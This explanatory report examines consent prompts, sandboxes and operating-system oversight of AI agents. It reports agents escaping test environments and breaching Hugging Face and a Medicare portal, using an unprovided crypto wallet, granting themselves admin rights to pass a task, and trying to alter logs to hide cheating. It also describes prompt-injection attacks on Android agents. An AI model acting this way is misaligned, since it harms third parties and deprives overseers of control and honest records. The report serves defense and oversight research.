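| The user approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user sets four standing rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People did much better here than in Anthropic's experiment, perhaps because each prompt described the action in plain language, with the recipient or amount. The model removed only harmless requests, so participants still saw all seven unrequested actions, but they blocked no more of them even with far fewer prompts.

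The standing rules did worst because people mostly didn't use them to decide in advance. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions they had not requested.

Yan's results need careful interpretation. Participants spent only a couple of minutes making decisions, which is too little time for much fatigue. Some of the unrequested actions were also arguably helpful, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed.

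*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports more encouraging results for agents that operate the screen. It tested dark patterns, designs that manipulate people into choices such as accepting hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for them when supervising an agent, often because they stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected. However, they focused on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page. Some also missed actions while switching between the agent's written plan and the screen.

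Noticing that someone has hijacked the agent is harder. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues gave 303 people realistic tasks to do with compromised agents. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé biased the agent's advice on whom to hire. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack. A user whose agent treats a forged bill as real faces the same difficulty, because the agent will present the payment as the one they requested.

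### Forty prompts or five

Suppose a task raises 40 prompts, one of them harmful, and the user examines a fraction $p$ of them without knowing which one matters. They examine $40p$ prompts, and each has a 1 in 40 chance of being the harmful one, so the chance of examining it is

$$40p \times \frac{1}{40} = p$$

The number of prompts cancels out. Reducing it helps only if the user then examines a larger share.

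The user may also examine the harmful prompt without recognizing the danger, so let $d$ be the chance that they recognize it. Whatever removes the other 35 prompts may remove the harmful one too, so let $f$ be the chance that the harmful prompt remains. The chance of catching the harmful action is then $f \times p \times d$. All the inputs below are illustrative, and the user has the patience to examine four prompts in either case.

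| | 40 prompts | 5 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Share examined ($p$) | 10% | 80% |
| Danger recognized if examined ($d$) | 75% | 75% |
| Harmful prompt still shown ($f$) | 100% | 90% |
| Chance of catching it | 7.5% | 54% |

That would be a sevenfold improvement, but it depends on the jump in attention, and the evidence for that jump is weak. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, and Yan's participants didn't become more careful when they saw fewer prompts. If the remaining five prompts look like the other 35, 80% is probably far too optimistic.

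A sandbox could realistically reduce 40 permission prompts to about six. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The agent can work freely inside the sandbox and needs permission only to act outside it.

Trębacz and colleagues give a similar illustration from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted the user. A separate model reviewed these 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven, so it stopped to ask the user about only three. In tests, the reviewing model missed about 10% of cases in which an agent went too far, and it doesn't review actions that stay inside the sandbox, even harmful ones.

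Like confinement in general, this approach suits coding better than tasks such as paying an electricity bill. According to OpenAI's documentation, when Codex operates the screen, prompts for access to apps still go directly to the user instead of to automatic review.

### What makes a prompt trustworthy

A careful user can still make the wrong decision if the confirmation prompt is misleading. Suppose a forged bill hijacks an agent that writes its own confirmation prompts, and the agent asks, "Pay your usual £80 electricity bill?" If the user approves, the money goes to the thief. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) argues that approval provides no security when an attacker can influence the description of the action.

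The system should therefore draw the prompt itself, based on the action it is about to carry out, not on the agent's description of it. The system also has to prevent the agent from operating the prompt, or the agent could press "Allow" itself. Windows protects its administrator prompts this way, but a prompt drawn by the harness may not be protected from an agent that can click anywhere on the screen.

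A prompt also can't stop code that runs before the user answers. Anthropic fixed three flaws in Claude Code that let code from a downloaded project run before the user had said whether they trusted the project.

Finally, the prompt has to name the right program and the right effect. Apple's *About the security content of macOS Sequoia 15.5* (2025) records a patch for a macOS flaw of this kind. Even without a flaw, a Mac user who starts an agent from Terminal may see a prompt that names Terminal rather than the agent.

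A prompt can identify a program more easily than it can describe the effects of approving a request. In its screen-recording reminder, Apple told users that an app was requesting to "bypass the system private window picker", a phrase that even a TidBITS writer didn't understand. Commands can be just as obscure, so Anthropic doesn't expect people without technical training to judge them.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much a better description helps. In one of their examples, a user lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, which it then asks to send. The recipient is approved and the filename is ordinary, so the prompt looks harmless unless it shows where the contents came from.

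They divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt. Each person judged six harmful and six legitimate requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
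| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in words | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped, although the difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, participants approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. People at home would probably be less suspicious than the participants, because half of the requests in the study were harmful, far more than anyone would meet in ordinary use.

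That prompt also took twice as long to answer as the simplest one. At 33 seconds each, five prompts would take less than three minutes, but 40 would take 22 minutes, and most people would rather pay the bill themselves than spend that long answering prompts.

For the forged bill, a good prompt would show that the account number came from today's email and doesn't match any earlier payment to the electricity company. The operating system would need the first fact from the mail app or the harness and the second from the bank.

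### Asking only before irreversible steps

Supporters of consent can reply that most of this evidence counts against constant prompts, and that rare prompts before serious steps may still work. OpenAI intends Codex to do low-risk everyday work without interruption and to stop for review before riskier actions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation when a step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope, while a log and a later check may be enough for low-risk navigation. Li and colleagues found that effective warnings interrupt the user's work and are easy to verify.

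This seems right, but rarity may not keep people alert. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes the supplied tests didn't reveal. Participants caught 28 of 71 such mistakes. When they missed one, they were usually confident that the code was correct. They caught 12 of 24 when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when it had completed one task correctly since then. These samples are small, but a single success may be enough to make people relax.

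Someone who pays an electricity bill through an agent might see one genuine prompt a month for years, and may then approve a forged bill out of habit. The prompt should therefore look different when something has changed. For example, a bank could accept a fingerprint for a payment to a saved account, but show a separate warning with the old and new account numbers when the account is new. Computer Control's hand-over step goes further by having the user press "Pay", though the user still has to notice the wrong number.

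Making prompts rare helps less with one-time grants. Users will seldom see the macOS 27.3 warning screens or the European override for uncertified assistants, but a scammer on the phone can talk a victim through either. Users also can't check the effects of a grant before they approve it. Limiting the grant to one app or one task at least reduces the harm from a mistaken approval.

Some steps can also be made less final. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* suggests that agents should prefer drafts, trial runs and deletions the user can undo. A bank could similarly hold an agent's first payment to a new account for a day and notify the customer, who could cancel it even after approving the prompt without reading it.

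## Do the technical boundaries hold?

A sandbox should still protect the user's files after the model has treated a forged bill as real and the user has approved a prompt without reading it. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which agents got past such boundaries or a boundary turned out not to exist. Researchers also attacked agents that operate Android phones. A remedy for one kind of boundary failure is often useless against another.

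| What fails | What helps | What doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel or sandbox has a flaw | Patches; a virtual machine as a further barrier | Stricter file permissions, which the same kernel enforces |
| A helper program outside the sandbox acts on the agent's output | Confining the helper or limiting what it accepts | A stronger sandbox around the agent |
| A permitted app or service does the forbidden thing for the agent | Fewer permitted services, with narrower functions | A virtual machine that can still use the service |
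| The agent believes false information | Checks on the action itself, such as who is being paid | Limits on files and apps that leave in what the task needs |
| The agent can change its own limits | Keeping the settings where the agent can't write | Telling the agent to leave them alone |

### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Some agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they expected to find the answers there.

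OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes fairly conventional containment. Each run had its own container, with no direct connection to the internet. Agents could install software packages from Artifactory, a storage service that OpenAI ran inside its research network. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and the reviewing model that OpenAI uses in its products.

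The containers couldn't connect to the internet directly, but they were allowed to fetch packages through Artifactory, which had internet access. Agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and used them to make it forward their requests to outside sites. They also used it to leave notes for agents in other runs. On 9 July, one agent gained administrator rights on the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, so the agent went through Artifactory instead.

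Once online, the agents found Hugging Face users' credentials already exposed on the internet and used them along with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI had already closed an earlier way out. Agents had taken over Artifactory in late June, and OpenAI rebuilt it after it crashed on 4 July. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had used a different flaw to reach the internet again. Fixing one flaw didn't restore the boundary, because Artifactory still had more access than the agents were supposed to have, and the agents kept looking for ways out.

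The agents' persistence had a lot to do with impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which draws on six days of work at OpenAI by researchers from two outside organizations, also describes a hack lasting several days that agents coordinated through the board. Agents that couldn't do what OpenAI had asked looked for another way to get the result, and no attacker had planted instructions to start the hack.

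Putting each agent in a virtual machine wouldn't have closed this route, because an agent with access to Artifactory could still get out through it. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from that environment.

Developers make similar exceptions on their own computers. In the website example, the MXC policy stopped the agent from downloading a code library. A developer who responds by allowing a whole package service relies on that service having no flaws or unexpected functions. Copying the one library into the project folder by hand is less convenient but much safer.

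### Kernel flaws and virtual machines

On 19 July, agents in the same environment escaped one of Artifactory's containers through a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel on their machine. They noticed the flaw and adapted a public exploit for it, which let them take control of the machine that hosted the container. From there they moved on to connected systems.

In a virtual machine, the same kind of flaw would have given the agents control of only the simulated computer. To reach the host, an agent needs another flaw, usually in the virtualization software. That software generally offers the agent far fewer functions than a full kernel, which leaves less to attack and less to check.

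For most people, this difference used to be fairly theoretical. Finding a new kernel flaw could take an expert weeks or months, and few attackers would spend that long on somebody's laptop. But if a model can search for flaws cheaply, or adapt a published exploit in the middle of a task, a container protects the host only until the model finds a usable flaw in the kernel.

The July incident supports part of this argument. The agents used a kernel flaw that was already public, which shows that a known flaw on a machine running an agent is an urgent problem, even if nobody outside is attacking the machine. They also found several unknown flaws in Artifactory within a few weeks, but Artifactory is a server application, so the incident doesn't show that these models could find a new kernel flaw whenever they needed one. OpenAI responded by requiring micro-VMs for all work in that research environment.

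Faster patching is the other defense. Installing a corrected kernel would probably have prevented the escape on 19 July. The models that help attackers can also help maintainers find flaws and release fixes before anyone exploits them. OpenAI has used its own models to search its critical infrastructure for flaws.

Releasing a security fix gives attackers a good idea of where the flaw was, so a user who waits two weeks to restart may be in more danger than before the release. On many Android phones, the fix also has to go through the phone's maker. Patching doesn't protect against a flaw that only the attacker knows about, which is the main reason to use a virtual machine as well.

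An easier measure is to use a seccomp filter to block the many system calls that agents don't use. This prevents agents from exploiting many kernel flaws, but not flaws in the calls they need.

### A boundary that was never there

After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched its own records for similar ones. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed, Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organizations.

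In each case, Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a piece of secret information. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment. Anthropic had turned off its usual classifiers and monitoring, but the models kept their safety training. The tests ran on machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or customer data.

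The three models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four of these runs, it recognized that the system was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. It had reasoned early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026.
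- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

None of the models exploited a flaw in a sandbox, so neither a patch nor a virtual machine would have helped. The remedy is to test the boundary before relying on it. Trying to open an outside website from the test machine could have revealed the problem.

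Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That reasonably describes the open connection, but it fits the behavior of Opus 4.7 less well, because the model continued after recognizing what it was attacking. Anthropic also acknowledges that Mythos 5's efforts to publish the package fell short of the behavior it wants.

People can be wrong about access on personal computers too, as the dispute over Muse showed. A user can test whether an agent can read the tax returns by putting a harmless file in the same folder and asking the agent to open it. If the agent opens it, the boundary isn't there. A refusal is weaker evidence that the boundary exists, because the agent may not have tried hard to open the file.

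### Damage on somebody else's server

A sandbox mainly protects the machine that runs the agent. It may do nothing for a website that the agent is allowed to visit.

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in Australia. After trying and failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI told the Australian government that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The model read some of the server's internal files and settings and created a small test file. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government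 website.

The agent was taking part in an internal evaluation that required it to find information online, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records, and the portal didn't hold individual private or financial data.

An operating system could have limited this agent to a list of approved sites, but the statistics portal would probably have been on the list. The list would then have allowed the attack, because a request that exploits a flaw in a website goes to the same address as a request for a table of figures. The portal's operators could have fixed the flaw, and OpenAI could have monitored what the agent sent, but neither did so in time. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August and emailed the agency responsible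 on 10 September. The agency's staff saw the email the next day.

The Medicare breach was one of many. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by mid-October. In one, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family needed to pay for something to complete a test. It found the details of a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it, and used the money. The model had questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that anyone could have taken the funds and that they were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation.

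Testers sometimes leave the internet connection open on purpose. OpenAI also disclosed tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.6 Sol made a server in its test environment reachable from the public internet. The server held material for attacking a program in the test. The setup didn't work, and there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server, but the institute considered the model's actions outside the permitted range. With the connection open, staying within that range depended on the model's judgement about which systems were part of the exercise.

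### From test environments to personal devices

These incidents all happened in research settings, which made them more likely in several ways. Many of the agents were told to hack something. ExploitGym included tasks that may have been impossible, and OpenAI gave some agents far more time to reason than its products allow. The companies had also deliberately removed safeguards. An agent paying an electricity bill works under very different conditions, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a consumer's agent will try to escape.

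When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the harness and standing instructions from its products, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The reviewing model used in Codex would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These results are encouraging, but standing instructions only influence a model's behavior and don't limit what it can access, and an attacker who runs a model on their own computer can leave them out.

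Both the hacking abilities and the software involved carry over to everyday use. An internal model did most of the hacking at Hugging Face, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers could already use, also took part. Developers also run Linux containers and package services on ordinary laptops.

It is also hard to notice when an agent crosses a boundary. OpenAI had security staff and automatic alerts, but when the staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run on 27 June, they advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI did not discover that its models were linked to the Hugging Face breach until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. An agent left working overnight on a home computer has nobody watching it.

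A personal computer also gives an agent more to misuse than a test machine does. The agent that used the cryptocurrency wallet had to find it first, but an agent running under a user's account may already have access to saved card details and a browser that is signed in to the bank. Running the agent under a separate account removes most of this access, and nobody has to predict what the model will treat as abandoned.

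### Attacks on agents that operate Android phones

In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested systems closer to consumer use. They attacked five popular open-source agents that operate Android phones from a computer: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. The harness runs on the computer, takes screenshots of the phone and sends it taps and text through Android's debugging connection for developers.

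The researchers assumed that the user had installed a malicious app that couldn't modify Android or the agent. They designed seven attacks and ran each 20 times per agent on two ordinary phones with Android 14 and 15. Every agent was vulnerable to at least six of the attacks.

| What the malicious app does | Permission it needs | Agents vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Displays text too faint for a person to see | Drawing over other apps | 5 of 5 |
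| Hides text behind the screen's rounded corners or camera cutout | Drawing over other apps | 5 of 5 |
| Shows a fake login page | Accessibility | 5 of 5 |
| Alters a screenshot before the agent collects it | Shared storage | 4 of 5 |
| Intercepts text that the agent sends to the phone | None | 3 of 5 |
| Reads text as the agent enters it | Accessibility | 5 of 5 |
| Gets the agent's computer to run a command | Depends on how the app plants the text | 4 of 5 |

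The attacks worked nearly every time, but the tests measured different things. The faint-text test checked whether models could read a harmless phrase, and six models read it in at least 18 of 20 trials at every level of faintness. This shows that an attacker can get an instruction to the agent without the user seeing it, but it doesn't show that the agent will obey. The fake login page is stronger evidence of harm, because all five agents typed the user's credentials into it every time. The tests used the models each agent's developers recommended, such as GPT-4o, which are old by late 2026.

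Android's sandbox didn't break in any of these attacks. In the faint-text attack, the malicious app used its permission to draw on the screen, and the agent used its own access to take a screenshot. The agent then treated the screen as a reliable description of the phone. The text couldn't mislead a person, because a person couldn't see it.

The last attack in the table crosses from the phone to the computer. In a demonstration, the user asked AppAgent to send a WeChat message to Alice, and the malicious app planted an instruction to type something else. AppAgent's harness put the model's text into a command without checking it, so the computer ran part of the text as a separate command. The demonstration used a harmless command, but an attacker could have taken over the computer. A stronger sandbox on the phone wouldn't help, because the harness runs outside it. Instead, the harness should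 pass the text purely as data. Open-AutoGLM, which encodes its text first, was immune.

Some other fixes are also straightforward. An agent can receive screenshots directly, as MobA does, instead of through storage that other apps can change. It can also send text so that only the intended app can receive it. Zhang and colleagues are less hopeful about faint text, because increasing a screenshot's contrast may not reveal everything hidden in it. They are also less hopeful about fake login pages, because Android gives these agents no reliable way to tell a genuine page from a copy. They warn that confirmation prompts fail if the model decides when to ask. A model that has accepted a planted instruction may treat the resulting action as routine.

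The study didn't cover assistants that come with the phone, or any agents on iPhones. Android's Computer Control should prevent some of these attacks. For example, under its strict policy, a malicious app would have trouble showing the assistant a fake login page. The forged electricity bill would still reach the assistant, because it arrives in the mail app that the assistant is supposed to read.

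An agent that reads the accessibility tree instead of screenshots can still be misled, because an app can put text in the tree that never appears on the screen. *Not an A11y* (2026) tests this mismatch on Android. An agent could compare the tree with a screenshot and ignore anything that appears in only one of them. This would catch much of the hidden text but not a false notice that is visible on the screen.

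SafeBreach also hijacked Gemini through a notification without any permission failing. Many apps display notifications that contain other people's words. Android delivered this one correctly, and Gemini had permission to read it. Google could therefore fix the problem on its own servers, without waiting for phones to install an update. That is an advantage over kernel flaws, but blocking one way of phrasing or delivering an instruction leaves the model open to others. Rules such as CSAgent's still apply when the model follows a malicious instruction.

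### Settings the agent can change

Some limits fail because the agent has the system permissions to remove them. During training, OpenAI asked an agent to publish a post on a test website that showed a particular time as its last update. The website had no way to set that time. The agent explored its environment and found that its browser was running with administrator rights. It used them to edit the system's list of who may act as administrator, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time. The scoring system rewarded it for succeeding, which made similar behavior more likely.

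The operating system allowed each step because somebody had given the browser rights it didn't need, so a kernel patch would not have stopped the agent. Running the browser under an ordinary account would have stopped it at the edit, unless the agent also found a security flaw.

Agents in the July incident did something similar on a larger scale. After gaining administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems, they created new network connections that may have exposed some internal machines to the internet. OpenAI now adds technical controls that prevent a program from changing its own network limits, even if an attacker has taken over the program.

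Personal computers have many settings of this kind. An agent that can edit its harness's configuration file may be able to add a rule that lets its commands run without a prompt. For this reason, macOS 27 and MXC both prevent agents from changing some settings. These protections can still fail if the user types an administrator password whenever the agent asks for one.

Records of an agent's actions need the same protection as the limits on those actions. OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their message logs so that the automated graders wouldn't notice they had cheated. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that the graders and monitors used. But if the only record of an electricity payment, for example, is a file in the agent's own folder, the agent can rewrite it after paying the wrong account.

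## Could operating-system vendors serve as an oversight layer?

OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face breach only after Hugging Face had announced it. If the company that runs an agent can miss something that large, there is good reason to have a second party watching. An oversight layer is a party or mechanism that can identify agents, observe what they do, limit them and stop them. It must also report what happened so that others can learn from it.

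Microsoft, Apple and Google are natural candidates because they already block malware on most of the world's personal computers and phones. Windows alone runs on more than a billion devices, according to OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026). Mitch Ashley, an analyst at the Futurum Group, thinks Microsoft's containers make Windows "the enforcement layer for agents", according to Cloud Native Now's *Microsoft Introduces Execution Containers to Keep AI Agents in Check*. That fairly describes what Microsoft is building for companies, but no vendor can do nearly as much on a home computer.

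### Identifying an agent

Under Microsoft's security principles, any agent that integrates with Windows must have a signature from a trusted source. The developer signs the agent with a secret key, which lets Windows check who published it and whether anyone has changed the file since. If the agent proves harmful, Microsoft can revoke the signature and block the agent.

A signature covers the harness, but not the model, which often runs on a server, or the text that the model reads. If a forged electricity bill hijacks an agent, the agent's signature is therefore still valid.

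The requirement also leaves out agents that work without Windows' new agent features, such as a script that takes screenshots and injects clicks through SendInput. Developers can also relax some of the checks by using developer mode, in which Windows can run Model Context Protocol servers that don't meet its usual standards for signing and containment, according to Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025).

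Beyond signatures, Microsoft lets companies give an agent its own identity in Entra, its identity service. The agent can also have an owner who handles the technical side and a sponsor who is accountable for its purpose, according to Microsoft's guide for administrators. In October, Microsoft said it was extending its detection of local agents to 60 types, including Claude Code and Codex, and adding Entra identities for unregistered agents that its security software had found, Help Net Security reported. People forget about agents, and a forgotten agent can keep its access. Under a policy still in preview, Entra notifies the owner of an agent that has been idle for 60 days, disables the agent's identity after 90 and deletes it after 455, according to Entra Diff.

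Home users get much less. Shivam notes that the Windows settings page for AI components lists the models built into Windows, but not the models people run through programs such as Ollama or OpenClaw.

Apple can identify the app that holds a permission, but macOS has no separate category for agents, so an agent and a window manager may use the same setting. Google can identify the assistants on Android's approved list. It is also extending developer verification to apps from outside its Play store, with the stated aim of having an accountable person or company behind each one. Students and hobbyists can avoid the full process if they distribute their apps to only a few devices.

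Strict rules can make agents harder to find. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* warns that if a company blocks agent identities, its teams may build agents under the generic identities that ordinary software uses. The company would then have more trouble telling agents apart from other software.

An independent laboratory could test how well an operating system identifies agents. It could install a hundred agents on ordinary computers, some as apps and others as browser extensions or scripts, and count how many the system listed as agents.

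### Observing and limiting it

On Windows, the quality of the record depends on whether the agent has its own account, as it does in a session container. Entra's sign-in logs also mark agents, so an administrator can tell whether an employee or an agent signed in to the payroll system. If the agent runs under the employee's account, much of this distinction between the two is lost.

Limits also depend on cooperation. When an agent on a company PC asks Windows for a container, Windows checks the request against the limit the administrator has set in Intune. It refuses a request that exceeds the limit and returns enough information for the agent to adjust, according to Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (2026). An honest agent can then ask for less and continue. The system initially covers the command-line versions of GitHub Copilot and Codex.

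For agents that don't cooperate, a company can list unwanted apps. If Intune finds a listed app on a laptop, even one that isn't running, the company can block the laptop from protected company data until the employee uninstalls the app. But administrators can't yet add editor extensions, standalone executables or npm packages (a common format for command-line tools) to the list, and many coding agents come in these forms.

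Most of this is also very new. In *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, Burgerhout (2026) reviewed the device-management announcements from Microsoft's November conference and found that almost everything was in preview or private preview. Burgerhout treats the private previews as a sign of where Microsoft is heading, not as something to plan around.

### Stopping it

A company's administrator can disable one agent's identity, disable the template used to create a group of agents, or block every agent in the organization. Microsoft Entra then refuses to issue the tokens an agent needs to sign in to company services. Administrators can also quarantine an unapproved agent so that it can't connect to other agents or company resources, according to Microsoft's *Ambient and autonomous security for the agentic era* (2025).

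Neither measure necessarily stops the program on the laptop. An agent may not need its own token if it works through a browser where the employee is already signed in. For such cases, Microsoft (2026) planned to preview a feature that would let Defender, its security software, block a coding agent while it was running.

A home computer has no administrator, so Microsoft's main option there is to revoke the agent's signature. Apple and Google have similar powers. Google can change Android's list of approved agents. Apple can block apps, and in one month of 2026 it blocked 2.9 million attempts to install or launch apps distributed illicitly outside its store and approved marketplaces, according to its *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026).

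Revoking an agent's signature stops every copy of it. If attackers used a forged bill to hijack a popular agent on 300 computers, revocation would also stop it for the millions of people whose agents were working normally. Mistakes at this scale can cause widespread harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike affected 8.5 million Windows devices. These were fewer than 1% of all Windows devices, but the economic and social effects were enormous because so many essential businesses used CrowdStrike, according to OKdiario. Wrongly revoking an agent would leave computers working, but a company that relied on the agent for invoicing might not be able to send bills that day.

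Microsoft recommends that administrators first run a block in report-only mode, which shows its effects without enforcing it. This is sensible for a planned change, but it delays the block during an attack.

Evidence is missing on how quickly vendors can stop a harmful program. They could publish how long they took to revoke one after the first credible report, and what share of devices had applied the revocation an hour and a day later. Apple and Google could already do this for malicious apps, but their annual reviews give numbers of apps and accounts and no times.

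### Reporting what happened

Microsoft's logs go mainly to the company that uses the agent. If an agent on that company's laptop attacks somebody else's server, the victim depends on the company to notice and share what it knows. This happened in the Medicare breach, which the Australian agency learned of from OpenAI.

Satya Nadella has called for timely disclosure of incidents and independent audits, according to *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises* in The Indian Express. Operating-system vendors could start with their own reports. Apple and Google publish annual totals for the apps they reject, but neither total separates agents from other apps.

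| Task | Microsoft | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Good on managed PCs, patchy at home | Identifies the app, but not whether it is an agent | Good for approved assistants |
| Observe | Detailed if the agent has its own identity | An indicator when one app controls another (beta) | Which assistant called which app, for seven days |
| Limit | Strong for agents that use containers | Limits for each app (beta) | Strong within Computer Control |
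| Stop | Can disable identities and revoke signatures | Can block apps and close developer accounts | Can block apps and remove approved agents |
| Report | Mostly to the company using the agent | No separate figures for agents | No separate figures for agents |

### Machines the vendors don't control

All of this assumes that the vendor's software controls the machine. On a rented Linux server, the operator usually has administrator rights. An operator who doesn't want anyone to watch an agent can leave out the logging, and no vendor can revoke the agent's permission to run. The owner of a modified phone may have removed the code that enforces Google's rules. An emulator, a program that imitates a phone on another computer, lets its operator choose much of what an app can learn about the device. Anderson's reference monitor has to be tamper-proof, which is very hard to achieve when the machine's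 owner has a reason to tamper with it.

Vendors can still help other companies recognize such machines. Microsoft is testing Windows Baseline Protection, which checks eight security features, including whether the PC started with trusted software and accepts only signed drivers. An app can get the result as a hardware-backed token that its server can verify, according to Mynavi News' *Windows 11に新セキュリティ機能、設定によってはアプリが起動できなくなる可能性* (2026). A bank could then refuse payments from a PC that failed the check. Microsoft plans a general release in 2027. Google reports that Android apps already make more than 20 billion checks a day with a similar service.

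These checks would make it harder to run an agent from a modified phone, but they don't detect agents. A fully protected laptop passes whether a person or an agent is pressing "Pay". The checks can also fail legitimate users. In 2022, Microsoft told gamers how to turn off one of the eight features to improve performance, and the PCs of gamers who did so would now fail. Windows Central's *Windows 11 is getting a security checkup* stresses that a failed result doesn't mean that anyone has compromised the computer.

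One of the main worries in AI safety is an agent with no user. It might copy itself to a rented server, pay the rent with money it had earned or stolen, and keep running without supervision. Controls on consumer devices would do almost nothing to prevent this. They wouldn't have prevented the 2026 incidents either, because those began in research settings.

Cloud providers are in a better position than operating-system vendors. They own the physical machines and run the virtualization software, so they can switch off a customer's virtual machine whatever operating system it runs. They also know who is paying. But they generally can't tell whether a particular virtual machine is running a dangerous agent or an online shop, and customers have good reasons not to want them looking inside. Microsoft and Google have some of this control, but it comes from their large cloud businesses rather than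 from making Windows and Android.

Present tools are far from providing this kind of oversight. In Microsoft's Agent 365, for example, a preview announced in May finds agents on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and Microsoft promised that administrators would later be able to start, stop and delete them. But it only covers agents in accounts that the customer has connected, so someone could hide an agent by not connecting its account.

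If the agent depends on a commercial model such as Claude or GPT, the model's provider can also close the agent's account. If the agent runs an open-weight model on privately owned hardware, neither a cloud provider nor the model's developer can intervene. That leaves the businesses the agent deals with, such as banks and websites, to intervene.

Governance researchers have looked at how to give those businesses more information. *Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues, assesses agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, and considers how they might work when no central company runs the agents. If each request carried an identifier, a bank could find out which agent sent it and who was responsible for that agent. China's industry ministry has since called for identity codes for agents. But an operator with something to hide would leave the identifier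 off, so the scheme only works if businesses can tell unidentified agents from people and give those agents less access.

How much all this limits vendors as overseers depends on where agents are running when they do harm. That would be much easier to judge if a public register of incidents recorded what kind of machine each agent was running on.

### The record with malware

The best evidence that operating-system vendors could oversee AI agents is their screening of apps and developers, the closest work they have already done. Apple reviewed more than 9.1 million app submissions in 2025 and rejected over 2 million of them. It also closed 193,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns. Google kept more than 1.75 million apps out of its store and banned over 80,000 developer accounts. Its scanner also found 27 million new malicious apps from outside the store.

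Apple also removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as something harmless, such as a puzzle or a calculator, and then changed to commit fraud. These large totals measure effort better than success, because they can't include the apps Apple hasn't discovered.

Google's figures have a similar problem. In 2024 it blocked 2.36 million apps and 158,000 developer accounts, according to TechSpot's *AI-powered defenses help Google shield Android users*, so both numbers fell sharply in 2025. The drop could mean that Google's defences are discouraging criminals, as Google believes, or that more bad apps are getting through. An outside laboratory could find out by testing a random sample of apps from each store every year and publishing the share that is malicious.

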